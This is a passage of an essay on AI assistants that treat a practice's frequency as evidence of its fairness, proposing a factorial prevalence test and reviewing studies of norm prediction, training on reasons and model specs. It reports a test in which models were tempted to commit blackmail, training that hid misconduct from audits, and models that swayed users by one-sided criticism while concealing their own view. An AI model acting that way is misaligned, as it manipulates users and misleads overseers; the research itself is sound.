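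The evidence that people follow the advice is mixed. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations did not differ significantly between any of the groups: they were £25.80 after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice.

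One reason may be that the chatbot adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. In the share model, an assistant that recommended whatever each landlord already did would leave x unchanged, even if every landlord followed its advice.

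But a single conversation about a donation may not be typical. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which many people reported following a chatbot's personal advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people's uptake of a chatbot's advice rose slightly over repeated sessions. People may also defer more on subjects they know little about, such as late-fee law, than on how generous to be.

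The evidence is weakest for the remaining link, from people's conduct back to later advice. Riis proves that a model can inherit the frequencies in filtered text, and Hoffman and Strezhnev observed that copied forms changed what was common in Philadelphia's leases. Neither study followed an assistant's recommendation into people's leases and then into a later assistant's advice. Vaid observed a complete loop among agents that read each other's code, but researchers have only modelled a loop that includes people.

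## How to test an adviser and keep the two questions apart

The easiest link in that loop to test is whether an assistant favours a practice because it is common, since the test needs no tenants or landlords. The experiments suggested earlier for lease clauses, pay, shop pages and phone monitoring all change how common the prompt says a practice is and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Researchers could bring them together in a factorial design, varying several things and trying every combination.

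### A test for prevalence inference

Each prompt would describe a practice in an invented town, so that the model couldn't rely on training data about a real one. The prompt would explain the burden the practice places on the people affected, and state that local law allows it and that either 10% or 80% of people there follow it. Some practices would be harmful, such as a lease clause that lets the landlord keep the whole deposit even if the apartment is undamaged, and others would be harmless, such as a clause that asks for rent by bank transfer.

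The researchers would ask the model "Is it common?", "Is it fair?" and "Should I accept it?" in separate conversations, and have it answer each on a scale from 0 to 100. The wording could follow *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, which described every offence and relationship in three ways so that no single phrase could decide the result. But that paper used yes-or-no questions, which would miss a model that went from finding a clause outrageous to finding it merely unfair.

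The quantity of interest is

prevalence effect = average fairness rating at 80% − average fairness rating at 10%

For the deposit and the bank transfer, the harm and the law are the same at both frequencies, so the effect should be close to zero. The test also needs practices for which frequency *should* matter, such as coordination conventions like keeping left on a busy staircase. The table gives invented ratings for one assistant, first at 10% and then at 80%.

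| Practice | Is it common? | Is it fair? | Should I accept it? | Prevalence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord keeps the whole deposit | 11 → 82 | 15 → 33 | 10 → 40 | +18 |
| Tenant pays by bank transfer | 12 → 81 | 88 → 90 | 85 → 92 | +2 |
| Keeping left on a busy staircase | 10 → 80 | 35 → 90 | 15 → 95 | +55 |

The first column of ratings only confirms that the assistant read the percentage. The 18-point difference for the deposit is a prevalence inference, because nothing that bears on fairness changed. The 55-point difference for the staircase is reasonable, because if only 10% of people keep left, someone who does so will be in the path of nearly everyone coming the other way. An assistant that ignored frequency altogether would do well on the deposit but give bad advice about the stairs.

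The assistant's advice on accepting the deposit clause rose by 30 points, and part of that rise may be reasonable, because if 80% of leases contain the clause, a tenant who holds out for a lease without it will have to search longer. The researchers could remove this reason by telling the assistant that the tenant already has an offer of a similar apartment without the clause. Any remaining rise would be harder to defend.

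### What could spoil the result

A model that has read "80%" might give a higher rating on a 100-point scale simply because 80 is a high number. Psychologists call this anchoring. To check for it, researchers could have half the prompts state how many leases leave the clause out, so that a common clause comes with a low number ("20% of leases leave it out"). Anchoring would then lower the ratings of common clauses, while a real prevalence effect would still raise them.

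The bank transfer is also a weak control because its rating starts at 88 and has little room to rise, like the ratings of admirable behaviour in Deutchman and colleagues' studies. The harmless practices should therefore include some that people find slightly annoying. The harmful practices should not include any whose harm depends on how many people follow them, such as keeping one's money in a public goods game.

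The effect may also be small. Deutchman's participants moved their own moral ratings by 1 to 6 points between the low and high frequencies. Suppose a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the researchers collect 200 independent answers at each frequency. The standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/200), or 1.5 points, so a difference below about 3 points could be due to chance. Collecting four times as many answers would halve that threshold. But more answers about the deposit clause only show how the model treats that clause, so testing new practices is better than repeating old ones.

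Two more versions would answer questions that the psychological studies left open. In one, the prompt would specify whether the practice spread through leases that tenants and landlords negotiated individually or through a template that everyone downloaded. By Bayes' rule, a careful adviser might give some weight to the negotiated leases and almost none to the copies. In the other, the prompt would omit the law. If the prevalence effect then grew, the model would be using frequency to fill a gap in its legal knowledge.

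The test should also include the question people actually ask, "Is this normal?" Models mostly distinguish what is typical from what is good when each has its own prompt, so a low score on three separate questions could be too reassuring. Researchers could delete any percentages from the model's reply and have human readers judge how acceptable the reply makes the practice sound. This would catch a reply that is accurate about frequency but leaves the tenant with a false impression.

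### Knowing what is normal, and where

An assistant that separates the two questions perfectly can still mislead people if it is wrong about what is normal. The evidence on how well assistants judge what is normal is encouraging for one country but rather poor across many.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. 555 Americans had rated how appropriate these combinations were from 0 to 9, and the researchers asked AI models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation and were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 people. Three later models beat between 96% and 98.7% of the people.

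The comparison favors the models, because they tried to predict the average while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who judge appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard, which is plausible for farting in an elevator. But this test counts somebody with unusual views as inaccurate even if they know what everyone else thinks. The models also made some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. Different models' errors were correlated.

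In the later study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of each of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. They compared the estimates with the large 2025 survey that linked how common a behaviour seems with how appropriate people find it.

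All four models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. If people in one country rate a behaviour one point more acceptable than people in another, a model with this tendency would typically show a gap of less than half a point, even if it correctly identified the more permissive country. The models often got this wrong, and for the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and measured differences was only 0.23 to 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour.

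Prompts in the local language helped a little. They removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, but the extra variation wasn't always accurate. In Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire, no model reproduced the real difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. The survey relied on convenience samples, and students made up 70% of respondents in the average society, but when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its accuracy barely improved.

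Both studies measured injunctive norms. Neither had a model estimate how often people do something, let alone how many leases contain a particular clause. People write less about ordinary leases than about manners, so there is no reason to expect models to be more accurate about leases.

### Saying more than how common it is

The simplest improvement is for an assistant to state the frequency with its source and population: "In a sample of 70 leases from the Boston area, 11 charged a late fee before thirty days." A user can then check the figure and see whether it covers their area. If the assistant knows of no count, it should say that it is guessing rather than substitute probabilities from verbalized sampling.

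A sourced percentage can also add to the confusion between common and acceptable, because people readily infer approval from frequency and nobody has shown that naming the source prevents this. When the assistant gives a frequency, it should therefore also give whatever determines whether the practice is acceptable.

For a lease, that is usually a statute. The evidence for naming one is fairly good, since stating the law helped the tenants in Furth-Matzkin's experiments. Models can also apply a written standard more accurately when it comes with detailed exceptions, as Badhe and Tiwari found with their 11 rules. Guidelines need more care than statutes. Nolo's rule of thumb for late fees, for example, could reflect either what a late payment costs a landlord or what landlords usually charge. If it reflects what landlords usually charge, an assistant that cites it is only reporting what is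 common.

The assistant can also suggest what the user could ask for instead. Most leases in the Boston sample had no early late fee, so a tenant who asks the landlord to change "five days" to "thirty" is asking for a common term. There is less evidence for this remedy. Suggesting an alternative lets the user act on the information, but the suggestions can also be biased, as when models told women to ask for parental leave and men to ask for stock options.

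These pieces also work when no statute applies. Suppose the woman who takes the notes at every meeting asks whether that is normal. An assistant could reply: "It's common. Women volunteer for this kind of work, and agree to do it, more often than men do. If you think colleagues should share the chores equally, your share is too big. You could suggest taking turns." Because the reply includes the standard it uses, she can reject that standard if she disagrees with it.

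### Training on reasons

These methods work only if the model uses them unprompted or the user knows what to ask. Developers could instead try to change the habit in training, and how they do so may affect how well the change carries over to new situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough. Some training reduced misconduct on the tests it targeted but not in separate audits, which is risky because it makes a problem harder to see. The methods that worked best taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or gave it a richer description of its character. Even training on simple conversations in which Claude advised someone facing a difficult ethical problem improved its conduct in very different situations.

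Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, gives figures for a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail. Training on responses that included ethical deliberation reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%. Training on the same responses without the deliberation reduced it only to 15%.

Another experiment on Anthropic's alignment research blog shows more directly why the reasons matter. Two models first trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, with one model's documents appealing to affordability and the other's to pro-American values. Both models then trained on identical examples of those preferences. Each model went on to apply the value from its own documents to new cases.

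A developer could train a model on a hundred replies that reject late fees charged in Massachusetts before rent is thirty days overdue. The same replies, word for word, might teach the model that these fees are wrong because few landlords charge them, or that they are wrong because a statute prohibits them. A model that learned the first reason would accept the fees wherever most landlords charged them, while one that learned the second would look for a similar statute in the next state.

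This is still an extrapolation, because the two experiments dealt with blackmail and cheese rather than contract advice, and neither measured a prevalence effect. Running the factorial test before and after such training would show whether reasons help here. The test should use practices that the training never mentioned, because otherwise the model could pass by memorising verdicts.

### The dispute over defaults

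A user who asks "Is this lawful?" makes clear which question to answer, but one who asks "Is this normal?" may mean "Is this common?" or "Is this acceptable?" Someone has to choose how the assistant interprets the question by default. It could defer to convention, to the user's apparent wishes or to its own judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that bear on this choice.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, but must stay faithful to what people intend. One of the new text's five core values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).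 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults, which users and developers can change.

Following social norms is a sensible default for how a model carries out a task, such as writing a letter of condolence, but it doesn't settle whether a norm is fair when somebody asks. The passages on intent in OpenAI's Model Spec are more useful for that question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The Spec is equally critical of a model that follows instructions only literally. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, raise these where appropriate, and leave the decision to the user.

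OpenAI had earlier explained why it doesn't want its models to act on the company's own view of what is good for society. If the models used that view to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Anthropic puts more weight on the model's judgment. Claude's constitution, as quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a choice between "clear rules and decision procedures" and "good judgment and sound values", and Anthropic chose the second. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to cope with new situations. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines, for instance on medical advice, because these can contain knowledge the model lacks. For tenancy questions, a guideline could be to ask which state the user lives in.

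For the late fee, the two approaches lead to the same reply. The thirty-day rule is relevant information that a literal answer would leave out, and an adviser using good judgment would include it too. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the Spec's new examples, so a model can't learn from those examples what to do in hard cases. The late fee is a similarly easy case. The note-taking is harder, because the custom is lawful, the woman's colleagues accept it, and the only objection is a view about fairness that she may or may not hold.

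There is a serious case for deferring to convention in such situations. Many people have shaped a custom and lived with its results, while an assistant's opinion comes from one company's training and reaches all the assistant's users at once. Users can also check a description of a custom by asking a neighbour, which is easier than checking an opinion. Leibo and colleagues argue that people who disagree about basic values still need shared expectations to live together.

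But an assistant that defers to custom passes on whatever is wrong with that custom, and it must know whose custom applies. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth, the US ratings were the second closest. These ratings weren't especially close to what Americans in the survey had said. An assistant that deferred to "convention" without asking where the user lives could easily apply its own estimate of American norms to someone in Lagos or Jakarta.

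### When the adviser pushes its own opinion

An assistant that relies on its own judgment can go wrong in the opposite direction. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 questions on which reasonable people disagree, including 50 about etiquette, such as whether an adults-only wedding is acceptable. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, help a user who leaned towards one side think the question through, or advise a user who faced the decision personally.

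Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the tested model had chosen. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards the model's side and s₂ the score when the user leans against it. Then

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

If the scores are 3 and 1, the model's own influence is 2 and the user's is 1. This model favours its own side whatever the user thinks, but less strongly when the user disagrees.

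All six models argued almost perfectly for the side they were asked to support, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and almost no sign of their own position. They differed when a user wanted help with a decision. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models mostly followed the user's lean, Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. Every model pushed its own view more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy.

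A model was also more likely to criticise a user's position if it had chosen the other side. Its replies were one-sidedly critical 46% of the time when the user disagreed with it and 16% when the user agreed. The table covers users who wanted to think a question through and had not presented the decision as their own.

| Model | Replies that one-sidedly criticised the user's position | Critical replies that disclosed the model's own view |
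|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

Overall, 85% of the critical replies did not mention that the model had a view. These models could argue either side at full strength on request, but a user who heard mostly one side had no way to know that the choice of arguments depended on the model's opinion. Criticism can still be what a user needs, and a model that has weighed the arguments will naturally find more to say against the side it rejected.

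In the three open models, Pradhan and colleagues could predict from the internal activity whether the model agreed with the user, even when its reply gave no sign. When they altered that activity to weaken the disagreement, Qwen's replies moved on average from 1.29 points in favour of its own side to 1.76 points against it. They suggest this as an early way to remove a model's stance from its advice, though at full strength the alteration garbled about half of Ministral's replies.

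The study is limited because it used a single English template for each kind of request, the user always stated a lean, and AI judges did all the scoring. Forcing a model to choose also doesn't establish that it holds a conviction. When made to choose on policy questions, Claude Sonnet 5 took a strong position on only 4% of them, compared with 73% for Muse, although the two models were similarly silent when they didn't have to choose.

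An assistant should tell the tenant which of its statements describe the law and which are its own opinion. "The landlord can't charge this before thirty days" is a claim about a statute, while "I think the fee is unfair even after that" is an opinion, and the tenant can weigh it as one. But this disclosure may not reduce the opinion's influence by much. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which warnings about flattering AI systems changed what people thought of the systems but did not reliably change how much the systems swayed them.

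The factorial test can measure these influences together if the prompt also varies what the tenant wants. The next table splits the invented fairness ratings for the deposit clause in this way.

| Leases with the clause | Tenant wants to refuse | Tenant wants to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 26 | 40 |

The rows average 15 and 33, so the prevalence effect is still 18 points. The columns average 18 and 30, so the tenant's wishes add another 12 points. The average of all four ratings, 24, is the assistant's own view of the clause, and the assistant should say so when it relies on that figure in a reply. Training that removed the prevalence effect could leave the effect of the tenant's wishes unchanged. In that case, the assistant would still give the clause a higher fairness rating when the tenant was eager than when the tenant was reluctant.
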